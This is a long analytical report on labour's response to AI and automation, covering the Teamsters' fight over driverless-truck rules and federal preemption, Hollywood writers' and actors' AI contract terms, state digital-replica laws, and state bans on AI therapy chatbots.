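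The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. Its 2024 draft limited heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour, and required companies to qualify for permits in stages and report more about their operations. Aurora, Kodiak and Gatik obtained permits, and testing has begun. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026) reports that in September Kodiak was carrying produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver.

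The Teamsters sued the DMV and other state agencies on 5 August. They asked the court to declare that the state adopted the rules improperly and to stop the DMV from enforcing them, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). The union alleges that the DMV did not properly assess the economic effects or give the public enough chance to comment. Teamsters California (2026) announced the case as an effort to protect the public from dangerous trucks, while the complaint, as DiFeliciantonio and Jenkins describe it, emphasises an "existential threat" to members' jobs. The two aims are compatible, but the court could rule for the union on procedure without deciding whether the trucks are safe.

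Jeff Farrah, who heads the industry association, called the lawsuit a "last-ditch attempt" to undermine the DMV. Even a complete victory in court might be temporary, because the DMV could carry out a fuller assessment and adopt the same rules again. The delay could still help the union, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and the next governor could sign a driver-in bill or tell the DMV to reconsider.

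### Federal preemption after the November elections

The industry's best chance of removing all the state restrictions at once is in Congress. On 22 May 2026 the House committee responsible for transport voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion bill to fund roads, bridges and transit for five years. The bill contains the first federal framework for autonomous trucks, which would require the Department of Transportation to write a safety standard within two years. Under that standard, a manufacturer would make a "safety case", a documented argument that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

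People disagree about how far the bill would override state laws that require a human driver in the truck. Vince Fong, the California Republican whose earlier proposal supplied parts of the text, thinks it would override them, and his office's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026) describes a federal framework placed "over state laws requiring human drivers". Sidley reads the preemption as narrow, and its account of the text is more convincing because it follows the procedure step by step.

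The bill would extend an existing provision that lets the Department of Transportation review state safety rules for commercial vehicles. The department can set aside a state rule that is stricter than the federal one if the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal regulation, or places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. A trucking company couldn't ask a court to strike down the state's law and would have to wait for the federal trucking agency to act, which the agency has seldom done. In 2018 the agency used the power against California's rules on drivers' meal and rest breaks, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision by deferring to the agency's reading of the statute. The Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference, so the next such decision would be easier to challenge.

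How much protection a state's law has would therefore depend on who runs the agency. The Trump administration favours driverless trucks. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, reports that the department's September strategy includes plans for driverless-truck regulations and interstate freight corridors. If the department wrote a rule permitting driverless trucks, it might try to use its existing power against a state that banned them, even without the new bill.

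The bill would also benefit labour. It would require a person aboard trucks carrying hazardous materials and vehicles that mainly carry children. Remote drivers would have to hold commercial licences and work in the United States, and their time monitoring a truck would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. The bill would give labour seats on an 18-member committee advising on the rules and provide grants to train drivers and mechanics. Peltzman's model predicts this kind of partial settlement, in which the politician gives neither side everything it wants.

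By the November elections, which gave Democrats control of the House from January, the full chamber had still not voted on the bill. Lawmakers had already put off a decision by extending existing funding until 11 December (Kimble, 2026). The bill would have to start again if it did not pass by early January, when this Congress ended. AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov't Funding* reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Sam Graves, still wanted to pass it by then. But Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought this unlikely with fewer than 20 working days left.

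Davis, who works for a group that wants transport spending reformed, complains that the next chairman, the Democrat Rick Larsen, intends to start from the same text. If so, the truck provisions will probably return in 2027, but the unions will be negotiating with a majority more inclined to listen to them. Some Republicans, such as Senator Josh Hawley, also sympathise with them. Their most likely target is the preemption clause, since a weak one would leave them free to keep campaigning in the states.

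### Which drivers have a union

The drivers most exposed to driverless trucks are mostly not Teamsters. Driverless trucks suit long motorway journeys between depots, and most drivers on those routes work for truckload carriers, which fill a whole trailer for one customer and are largely non-union. The Teamsters are strongest in parcel delivery, especially at UPS, where their contract covers more than 300,000 workers. Many of those workers carry packages to people's doors, which a driverless van cannot do by itself.

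In 2018 the sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated that autonomous trucks could replace up to 294,000 long-distance drivers. About 83,000 worked in parcel delivery or for carriers that combine small shipments, where pay was better and unions were stronger. The other 211,000, or 72% of the total, worked for truckload carriers with lower pay and high turnover. The parcel firms' long-distance drivers, who move trailers between sorting centres overnight, have some of the best jobs in the industry, so some Teamsters members have a great deal to lose.

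This pattern fits Olson's account of lobbying as a by-product. The Teamsters can fight about driverless trucks because dues from parcel workers and many other members already pay for their lawyers and lobbyists. Non-union drivers benefit without paying those dues. They also have the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which publishes Land Line and sells its members insurance, much as Olson would expect. A driver who belongs to neither group can do little. Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026) describes one who appealed to Congress alone, asking it to keep drivers in autonomous trucks.

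The weight limits reflect the union's priorities. California's 10,000-pound threshold would have covered the parcel vans that Teamsters drive, though truckload drivers gain nothing from including them. Kentucky's 62,000-pound threshold left the vans out. Drivers' knowledge of the job matters as well as their income. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International quotes Krystal McLeod, a parcel driver and Teamsters official in Lexington, Kentucky, who noted that truckers sometimes have to adjust a trailer's axles at a state line. Engineers could presumably arrange for someone else to do this, but people who do the job notice such details first.

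### How many jobs

Union figures for the jobs at stake vary. In 2023 the head of the California Labor Federation, Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, estimated that removing drivers from trucks would eliminate 250,000 jobs in the state, while Teamsters officials put the number of commercial truck drivers there at about 200,000. For the 2026 lawsuit, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives the union's figure as around 400,000 jobs, but *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (Carscoops, 2026) gives 200,000. The new regulations also cover lighter vehicles, so the larger number may include people who drive vans and cars. It is a count of jobs that might one day be affected, not a forecast of redundancies.

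Independent estimates put a smaller share of the industry's jobs at risk. The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco concluded in 2020 that 300,000 to 400,000 heavy-truck jobs were at risk nationwide, because only long-haul work is easy to automate and short-haul drivers do much besides driving. Their range is close to Viscelli's, but he added that new local driving jobs might replace those lost, probably at lower pay.

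The industry predicts that jobs will increase. Its letter to Colorado cites a federally funded study, which found that automating long-haul trucking would add 26,400 to 35,100 jobs a year on average across the economy and raise workers' annual earnings by more than $200 each. Models like this one generally assume that people who lose a job soon find another, and much of the union's doubt is about that assumption. Average gains across the economy may also do little for a 58-year-old who has driven for 30 years.

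The letter also describes a shortage of 78,000 truck drivers, an estimate by the trucking companies' association. If a shortage exists, driverless trucks could fill jobs that nobody wants and displace few people. Some labour economists doubt that it does, because firms that can't fill poorly paid jobs with long absences from home could offer better pay.

### How safe the trucks are

The industry association reports that autonomous vehicles have driven more than 145 million miles on American roads, with a strong safety record. Robotaxis drove most of those miles, in cities and at lower speeds. Waymo's researchers have found that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But a loaded truck on a motorway can weigh 80,000 pounds and takes much longer to stop than a car.

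Evidence about the trucks comes mainly from their makers. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports Kodiak's statement that its safety case for long-haul driverless trucks was 93% complete in September and that the company expected to start commercial service by the end of the year. That percentage measures progress through the company's own checklist, not how often the trucks would crash.

Crash statistics will take a long time to show whether driverless trucks are safer than trucks with drivers. In the United States, large trucks are involved in somewhat under two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Driverless trucks would have to cover about 176 million miles without a fatal crash to establish with 95% confidence that their rate is below 1.7. A truck making the 240-mile trip between Dallas and Houston twice a day covers about 175,000 miles a year, so 1,000 trucks would need about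 a year. Injury crashes are much more frequent, so comparing them would take far fewer miles, provided that researchers match the roads, weather and time of day.

The union has a reasonable case for caution while the evidence is this thin, but it has not shown that a human observer solves the problem. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona, and investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. We also do not know how many crashes observers would prevent once the machines had improved, and that is the benefit the public would be paying for.

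### What would settle the dispute

Newsom and Polis both leave office in January 2027. If legislators in California or Colorado then pass another bill requiring a human driver in the truck and a new governor signs it, the main obstacle was the two departing governors, and an organised union can get the rule it wants when the governor is willing. If the majorities shrink once a signature looks likely, many of the earlier votes were symbolic, cast in the expectation of a veto. In Colorado, supporters could also send the bill to the governor by April, which would leave time for a vote to override a veto.

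The Teamsters' record of blocking bills needs a proper count. A researcher could list every state bill on driverless vehicles since 2017, with its legal default, its subject and the groups that lobbied on it, and compare the failure rate of bills the union opposed with that of bills it ignored. If the two rates were similar, the union would be taking credit for bills that failed because passing any law is difficult.

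A useful safety study would be run by someone other than the companies or the union, and would compare injury crashes per mile for driverless trucks, trucks with an observer and ordinary trucks on the same routes. If driverless trucks proved safer and the Teamsters still refused any standard that a truck could meet without a driver, their case would rest on jobs alone. The advisory committee in the BUILD bill would be a good place to find out whether they would refuse, because its labour members would have to help decide which tests a truck should pass.

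## AI terms in writers' and actors' contracts

Hollywood's writers and actors won limits on AI through union contracts rather than legislation. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, struck for 148 days. SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors and other performers, struck for 118 days (Kay 2026, *SAG-AFTRA, studios reach tentative deal*). Both unions won contract clauses on generative AI and extended them in 2026 without striking. Like the Teamsters, the writers first asked for something close to a ban, but most of the terms the two unions signed instead set a price for using AI or require a performer's consent.

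### How an industry-wide contract works

The big studios and streaming services bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). Each union negotiates one contract with the alliance, which sets minimum pay and conditions on productions by every company that signs. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work for companies that haven't signed.

Employers can accept expensive terms more easily when they bargain together. If only one studio promised to pay for digital copies of actors, it would have higher costs than its rivals, but if they all promise, none is at a disadvantage. American antitrust law normally stops competitors from agreeing on what to pay, but it makes an exception for bargaining with a union.

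A strike puts more immediate pressure on studios than lobbying puts on legislators, because a studio whose writers walk out soon has nothing to film. Suppose an AI clause would cost the studios $40 million over the life of a contract, and a strike would cost them $10 million a week. If they expect the strike to last more than four weeks, accepting the clause is cheaper. Strikers lose income too, so the threat works only if employers believe that members will hold out. Dockworkers have used the same kind of leverage against automated cranes.

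The 2023 strikes won large concessions on AI from the studios. According to WGA (2023), on 1 May, just before its strike, the guild wanted to stop AI from writing or rewriting scripts, stop companies from treating AI text as source material, and prohibit training on members' work. The studios rejected all three demands and offered an annual meeting about technology. By September they had accepted modified versions of the first two, but not the third. By the guild's own estimates, the whole deal was worth $233 million a year, compared with the $429 million it had asked for and the $86 million the studios had offered, so it won about 43% of the difference. These figures don't separate the AI terms from pay and staffing.

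The actors' dispute was partly about when a studio could ask for consent to a digital replica. In a message to members during the strike, SAG-AFTRA complained that the companies still wanted "consent" on the first day of employment, when an actor is least able to refuse. The final contract forbids producers to obtain consent at hiring for use in other films, except for projects they have already identified, such as the rest of a trilogy.

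The Milken Institute, a think tank, estimated that the strikes had cost California's economy about $5 billion by September 2023. Camera crews, caterers and drivers bore much of that cost, though they had no say in the strikes. Even so, a Gallup poll that August found that 72% of Americans sympathised more with the writers and 19% more with the studios.

### What the writers won

Article 72 of the writers' 2023 contract, which *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces in full, is based on the rule that AI is not a writer. AI-generated text therefore doesn't count as "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns writers their fees and credits.

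Suppose a studio gives a writer a screenplay from a chatbot and asks for a rewrite, which normally has a lower minimum fee than a new screenplay. Under Article 72, the studio must tell the writer that a chatbot wrote the draft and pay at least the full screenplay minimum, plus a supplement for writers who start without assigned material. The chatbot's draft doesn't affect the writer's credit or claim to "separated rights", which, for example, let a story's original author earn money from sequels. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the first writer's script, the second gets only the rewrite minimum.

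This removes most of the saving on the first writer's fee, but a studio can still start from an AI draft. Nicole Carpenter points out in *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract* that the contract regulates AI text without banning it. A staffing rule elsewhere in the contract more directly limits a studio's ability to hire fewer writers. A season of 13 or more episodes needs at least six writers, unless one person writes all of it. The guild had asked for as many as 12 on the longest seasons.

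Under the writers' contract, writers may use AI if the company agrees, and the result counts as their own work. A writer who drafts with a chatbot still gets the full fee, even if the work takes less time. A company can't require a writer to use a text generator, though it can require other tools, such as software that checks for plagiarism. The contract gives viewers no right to know which lines a program wrote. These terms fit the view that organised groups protect their own income, since they secure writers' pay whether or not a person wrote the words.

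The writers won least on AI training. The 2023 contract only reserved the guild's right to argue that using writers' work to train AI was unlawful, although a labour scholar quoted by Carpenter thought it prevented studios from doing so. The 2026 contract adds a narrow duty to notify (WGA 2026). A company must tell the guild if it licenses scripts, for payment, to an unaffiliated firm to train a commercial AI system that the public can use. The guild can then ask for a meeting, where the two sides may discuss payment to writers. The clause doesn't cover a studio that trains its own model on its own scripts, and the contract doesn't bind AI developers that copy scripts without a licence.

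The Writers Guild of America has taken the issue of AI training to courts and legislatures. Its *Know Your Rights* page lists briefs in the *New York Times* case against Microsoft and OpenAI, and a California bill that would make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The page also advises writers to refuse AI transcription of their pitches, because a transcript amounts to unpaid written work.

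The writers' biggest gain in 2026 was money for their health fund, which had run short as jobs disappeared and medical costs rose. The WGA's summary of the deal puts the companies' new contributions at $280 million over four years. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* rightly called the summary "fairly light" on AI. Writers needed health insurance immediately, while a stronger clause on AI training would have helped them later, if at all.

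### What the actors won

The actors' contract distinguishes a digital replica, which copies a real performer, from a synthetic performer, which copies nobody identifiable. Under SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), a producer must normally give an actor 48 hours' notice before a scan and get separately signed consent. To use the replica in new scenes, the producer must also give a "reasonably specific description" of the use. If an actor works for one day and the replica then plays scenes that would have taken another four, the producer usually owes the actor four more days' pay. The producer must estimate the number of days in good faith. The actor also earns residuals, which are paid when a film or programme is shown again.

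Consent protects famous actors better than unknown ones. A producer may use the employment contract to ask for consent to a replica in the same film, and an unknown actor who refuses may lose the role. The payment rule matters more to such an actor because it removes much of the producer's reason to ask.

The 2026 contract closed several gaps, which Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes.

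| Subject | 2023 contracts | 2026 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| AI and writing credit | AI text earns no credit and doesn't reduce the writer's fee | Unchanged |
| Training on scripts | Guild reserves its legal claims | Notice of some paid licences, and a meeting on request |
| Training on performances | Regular meetings about possible payment | Notice of some paid licences, and a meeting on request |
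| Replica of an actor hired for the film | Consent and pay, if the actor took part in making the replica | Also covers replicas made from ordinary footage |
| Replica from another source | Consent, with pay left to negotiation | Consent, at least the day rate, and residuals |
| Replica that dubs the actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
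| Replicas during a strike | No specific rule | Barred if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Producer must also show "significant additional value" |

Producers now need a business reason for asking to scan a performer, although they don't have to give it unless asked. They must keep replicas secure, and they remain responsible for a replica they sell unless the union approves the buyer.

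Directors strengthened their authority over AI-generated footage in their own 2026 contract. They also won an employer-funded training programme, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* by Jackson Lewis, a law firm for employers.

### A synthetic actor in a small role

Synthetic performers worry actors more than digital replicas do, because there is no real person to ask for consent or to pay. The issue became urgent in September 2025, when a production company promoted an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood. SAG-AFTRA reminded producers that they generally had to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer (statement reposted in Pixelated Geek, *SAG-AFTRA releases statement on Synthetic Performer*, 2025).

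Suppose a studio wants an AI-generated hotel receptionist with a few lines, a part that would take a union actor two days. The 2026 clause applies because the character looks human, resembles no identifiable person and has a generated voice. If a human supplied the voice, the character would not meet the clause's definition of a synthetic, but a voice actor would then get work.

The studio must notify the union and bargain on a fixed timetable. It must also show that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" to the film, compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. If the receptionist had to fall down a lift shaft, for example, the studio would need to explain why it couldn't hire an actor and use a replica for the fall. This receptionist stands behind a desk, so the only obvious advantage of using a synthetic performer is the lower cost.

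According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the two sides included no agreed definition of value, so it is unclear whether a lower cost counts. The union would presumably argue that value "to the motion picture" means something viewers could notice. If the talks fail, the union can go to arbitration, in which a private judge makes a binding decision. The arbitrator can award more than the actor would have earned. However, the talent agents' summary includes no union veto or power to halt filming.

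The size of the damages can determine whether a studio saves money by using a synthetic performer without the union's agreement. Hiring an actor for two days at roughly $1,300 a day, plus pension and health contributions, would cost about $3,200. If the synthetic performer costs $500, the studio saves $2,700. With a 50% chance of losing in arbitration and damages capped at the cost of the actor, the expected penalty would be at most $1,600, less than the saving. If the arbitrator awarded three times the cost of the actor, the expected penalty would be $4,800, more than the saving.

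If a studio wanted a synthetic in just one part, legal fees alone would probably exceed the saving. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the process should take about a month, which would also disrupt a shooting schedule. But a studio that wanted synthetics in 400 small parts would save more than $1 million, and a single favourable ruling might open the way for the rest. The deterrent is therefore weakest when a studio wants to replace many actors.

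Before the talks, people in the industry expected the union to ask for a "Tilly Tax", which would have required a producer using a synthetic performer to pay a union actor's wage for the part into a fund. The tax would have removed most of the saving on every such part, no matter how many a studio wanted, but any studio willing to pay could have used synthetic performers without giving a reason. Studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider the tax because the use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Crabtree-Ireland argues that uncertainty about what an arbitrator would decide is itself a deterrent. That may be true for a cautious studio, at least until the first ruling.

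### Games and commercials

Video-game performers, who supply voices and movements, had a longer dispute. Members of SAG-AFTRA authorised a strike in 2023 with a 98.32% vote, and it lasted from 26 July 2024 until June 2025. According to a comparison of the proposals from March 2025 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), the union wanted protection for any new AI use of a performance, whenever it was recorded. The employers wanted to cover only work recorded after the contract took effect, which would have excluded years of existing recordings.

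SAG-AFTRA also signed agreements with individual developers, covering more than 100 games within a few months, according to its *National Executive Director & Chief Negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland Presents A.I. Report*. This pressured the companies that held out, because their competitors could keep recording. In July 2025 about 95% of voting members approved a contract that requires consent for replicas and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. The 2026 film and television contract includes a similar protection.

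The advertising industry conceded more than the film studios, without a strike. Members approved new commercials contracts by 96.9% to 3.1% in May 2025. The contracts prohibit the use of members' performances to train generative AI without consent, according to *Members vote 96.90% to 3.10% to approve the Commercials Contracts* (Von Till, Fritch and Crabtree-Ireland, 2025). The film studios have agreed only to notify the union about certain licences. The advertisers' concession was probably worth less, since old commercials have little value as training data, while a studio's film library could be worth a great deal. A new television animation contract with expanded AI terms went to a vote in October 2026, according to *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026).

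### From contracts to statutes

The unions also asked legislators to extend parts of the contracts to companies that hadn't signed them. In September 2024 Governor Newsom signed AB 2602, a California bill that SAG-AFTRA had sponsored. Under the law, workers can't be held to a contract clause that allows a digital replica to do work they would otherwise have done in person, if the clause lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses and they had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The quoted phrase closely follows the actors' 2023 contract. Performers with a union contract on replicas already had this protection, so the law mainly helps people such as non-union models and audiobook narrators. Union members also benefit, because employers have less reason to turn to non-union performers for cheap replicas.

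Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1836, which requires consent from the estates of dead performers. In the same month he vetoed the Teamsters' second bill to require a human driver in autonomous trucks. The actors' bills placed a much lighter burden on companies. They required a clear description and a signature, and the largest studios had already accepted similar terms, whereas the truck bill would have removed the main saving from driverless trucks.

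A New York law much like AB 2602 has been in force since January 2025. In December 2025 the state added two more. One requires the consent of heirs for some commercial replicas of dead people. The other, in effect since June 2026, requires advertisers to tell audiences when a performer is synthetic, which the actors' and writers' contracts don't. But its penalties, $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, are small compared with the budget of a national campaign, and trailers for films that use synthetic performers are generally exempt.

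The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, would give everyone a right to control digital replicas of their own voice and likeness. It would also make websites liable in some cases for hosting unauthorised copies. Sponsors from both parties reintroduced it in April 2025 with support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, record companies, YouTube and OpenAI. The bill is aimed mainly at fakes of real people and would leave companies free to train models on performances, which helps explain this range of support. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that websites would remove lawful parody to avoid lawsuits. SAG-AFTRA, which has also backed bills on frontier AI, was still lobbying for NO FAKES in spring 2026, according to its *A Letter From the National Executive Director* (2026). Like the BUILD bill on trucks, NO FAKES will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January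 2027.

### Who lies outside the contracts

In film and games, as elsewhere, many of the workers most exposed to AI have no union contract with AI terms. The writers' and actors' 2023 agreements exclude "traditional AI" of the kind studios already used for computer graphics and visual effects, and their unions don't represent the artists who do that work. Most visual-effects artists work for outside contractors without a union, although small groups at Marvel and Disney voted to join one in 2023. The game contract covers performers, but most artists who draw the characters and scenery have no union contract. Animators at the big Los Angeles studios have a union, the Animation Guild, but in late 2024 it settled mainly for notice and consultation on AI.

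The actors' terms are also weaker in cheap new formats. Pay is generally negotiable for "vertical programs", short dramas that people watch on their phones. The 2026 contract lets the union ask for a meeting if a studio makes them on more than an experimental scale. If talks fail, the union may publish its recommendations to performers. Low-budget productions have the most to gain from synthetic actors, and many of the companies that make them have never signed a union contract.

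These gaps suggest that workers' protection from AI depends more on whether they are organised than on how exposed they are to it. A character designer may be easier to replace than a film star, but the film star has a union that can stop production. The writers' and actors' strikes probably encouraged some other workers to organise, but a studio that can't save money on actors has more reason to look for savings among its non-union artists.

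### What the employment figures show

Writing jobs have fallen sharply since the 2023 contract. The guild's western branch counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than the season before. The strike accounts for part of the fall, and streaming services had also begun cutting their spending before studios could use much AI. In Los Angeles, the permit office FilmLA counted 16% fewer days of filming in 2025 than in 2024, partly because productions had moved to places with lower costs or larger tax credits.

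We can't judge from these figures whether the AI clauses worked. Jobs might have fallen further without them, or the clauses may have made no difference because few studios were trying to replace writers. The figures do show a limit of minimum staffing rules, which can't protect writers' jobs when programmes aren't made.

In a 2024 survey of executives at 300 entertainment companies, about three quarters reported that generative AI had helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their divisions. The consultancy CVL Economics, which ran the survey for the Animation Guild and other groups, predicted that the technology would affect about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. But "consolidate" can mean anything from a merged job title to a mass redundancy, and the groups that paid for the survey had reason to want a large number.

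### Has anyone tested the clauses?

No arbitrator appears to have published a ruling on the synthetic-performer clause or on Article 72. In May 2026 the studios were still calling synthetic performers hypothetical, so there may have been nothing to rule on. The closest case is a charge that SAG-AFTRA filed with federal labour officials in May 2025 over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game *Fortnite*. The actor's estate had agreed to the use, but the union alleged that the company had failed to bargain over replacing the performers who had been imitating him.

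The lack of cases could mean that the rules deter producers, that the technology wasn't yet good enough to tempt them, or that breaches are hard to detect. A writer may not recognise a chatbot's draft if the studio hides its origin, and studios can insist on confidentiality when they discuss their AI use with the unions.

### Four years without a strike

The 2026 contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The studios had wanted a five-year contract with the writers, according to Screen Daily. They proposed the fourth year to the actors to make the industry more stable, and the union accepted once the studios had "made it worthwhile to members", according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). In AFP's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026), Crabtree-Ireland credits the mostly peaceful talks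 to studios that "came to the table with a different perspective". The unions were also less willing to fight after three years of shrinking employment. An actors' strike never seemed likely, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

| Contract | Strike | Vote in favour | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | 148 days | 99% | About 9,000 votes |
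| Actors, 2023 | 118 days | 78% | 38% |
| Writers, 2026 | None | 90.4% | 4,738 of more than 11,000 |
| Actors, 2026 | None | 91.4% | 19.3% |

Fewer than one in five eligible actors voted for the 2026 deal. Members who were angry about AI could have voted against it, so the result suggests acceptance, but with such low turnout it is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the AI terms. Many may have voted for the deal because of its pension and pay provisions, or not voted because they assumed the result was certain.

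A four-year term is a considerable risk for the unions. Contracts like these normally forbid strikes while they run, so neither union can strike over AI, its main source of leverage, until 2030. AI clauses can become outdated quickly. The actors' 2023 contract defined a replica of a hired actor as one made with the actor's "physical participation", which usually meant a scan. By 2026 studios could make a replica from ordinary footage, and the union had to wait for the next negotiation to get that covered. The 2023 contract was also signed three months before OpenAI first showed Sora, its video generator.

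The 2026 terms may last longer because they depend less on how the technology works. "Significant additional value" can apply to tools nobody has invented yet, and both unions keep the right to regular meetings about studios' use of AI. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that bargaining over real projects would help produce more concrete terms in the next contract. But those talks will happen without a strike threat, so the studios can decline anything the contract doesn't already require.

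In the longer term, strikes may become less effective. They work because studios can't make films without writers and actors. The 2026 contract stops studios from using many replicas during a strike, but that clause won't help much if a studio can keep filming with convincing synthetic actors. By 2030 the unions may need stronger protection but have less power to demand it.

### What would settle the dispute

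The first arbitration over a synthetic performer will show whether the actors' contract nearly bans such performers or only makes studios pay to use them. If the arbitrator accepts lower cost as "significant additional value", producers will be able to replace actors in small parts whenever it is cheaper. If the arbitrator rejects that argument and awards several times the actor's pay, few studios will try to replace them. A modest award would make the clause work as a fee, much like the tax that the studios refused but probably smaller.

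The unions could also publish yearly counts of the notices they receive about synthetic performers and training licences, without naming the projects. If the counts stayed near zero while non-union productions widely adopted synthetic performers, the rules would probably be deterring studios. If non-union producers weren't using them either, the technology or audience demand would more likely explain the low counts.

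The best evidence on jobs would come from small speaking parts, where producers can most easily replace actors with AI. A researcher could count the human actors in such parts per hour of finished drama, on union and non-union productions with similar budgets, from 2023 to 2030. Counting per hour would remove the effect of studios making fewer programmes. The same study could ask viewers whether they knew which performers were real, and whether they minded. The contracts have given union members a say over AI, but there is little evidence so far of how the contracts have affected audiences.

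## Licensed professions and the limits on AI practice

Therapists, doctors and lawyers have less need to strike than writers and actors do, because the law already reserves much of their work for people with a licence. Their associations mostly ask legislators to confirm that machines may not do that work. People disagree about whether these rules protect patients from bad advice or professionals from losing patients to AI programs.

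### How a licence keeps others out

A certificate protects only a title, so people without one can still do the work. A licensing statute restricts the work itself by defining the profession's scope of practice, meaning the tasks that only licence holders may perform. Anyone else who performs them commits the offence of unauthorised practice, which can lead to a fine, a court order or, in some professions, a criminal conviction. Licensing boards issue the licences and investigate complaints.

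About a fifth of American workers hold a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with roughly 5% in the early 1950s. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that licensed workers earn about 18% more than similar unlicensed ones. A later study by Kleiner, Maury Gittleman and Mark Klee put the premium at about 7.5%. For a licensed worker earning $60,000, the licence would account for between $4,200 and $9,200 of that. Both estimates adjust for education and other differences between workers, unlike Stigler's comparison of licensed and unlicensed professions.

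North Carolina's dental board shows how a profession can use these powers. In the 2000s, beauticians and shopping-centre kiosks began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening providers and others to stop. Some of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and the cheaper services disappeared.

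The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that a board controlled by active members of the profession is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A board that sent similar letters to AI companies on its own initiative could therefore face an antitrust case, but a legislature could pass a statute to the same effect without that risk. This gives professions a good reason to take their concerns about AI to legislators.

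### Bans on AI therapy and bans on posing

Nevada and Illinois passed the first laws on AI therapy in 2025. *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements* (Helms, 2025), a memo to a California licensing board, summarises both. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists the states that followed.

| State | In force from | Main rule |
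|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 1 July 2025 | No AI may claim to be a therapist or provide care within a therapist's scope of practice |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | Companies may offer mental health services only through a human professional |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | No AI may present itself as a qualified mental health professional |
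| Maine | 29 July 2026 | No AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | No AI therapy chatbots |
| Rhode Island | 1 January 2027 | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy |

Tennessee's law differs from the rest because it bans AI only from posing as a mental health professional. A chatbot that tells users it is a program and then helps them with their depression doesn't break it. According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Idaho passed a similar law in the same week, and Utah allows mental health chatbots that make the required disclosures. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems to use words or letters that imply a healthcare licence, and treats each use as a separate violation.

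A law against AI posing as a therapist gives therapists little protection from competition, because it removes only a false claim and leaves the service available. A ban on AI therapy takes the service away even from people who know they are talking to a machine and prefer it. Unless AI therapy is itself dangerous, a ban on it is therefore much better evidence that the profession is guarding its market.

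Supporters of the wider bans reply that honest labelling doesn't make the advice safe. A ban on false titles also leaves a legal grey area, because a chatbot can behave like a therapist without calling itself one. *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, describes continuing concern about chatbots that claim to be doctors and psychologists despite recent legislation.

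Illinois exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials from its law. Peer supporters have been through mental illness or addiction themselves and offer encouragement without treatment. These exemptions are weak evidence of whether the law was meant to protect therapists from cheap competitors or the public from unqualified advice, because either aim alone would presumably have been a reason to restrict clergy and peer supporters too. Legislators may have left them alone for political reasons, because both groups have sympathetic defenders and the constitution's protection of religion makes pastoral counselling very hard to regulate.

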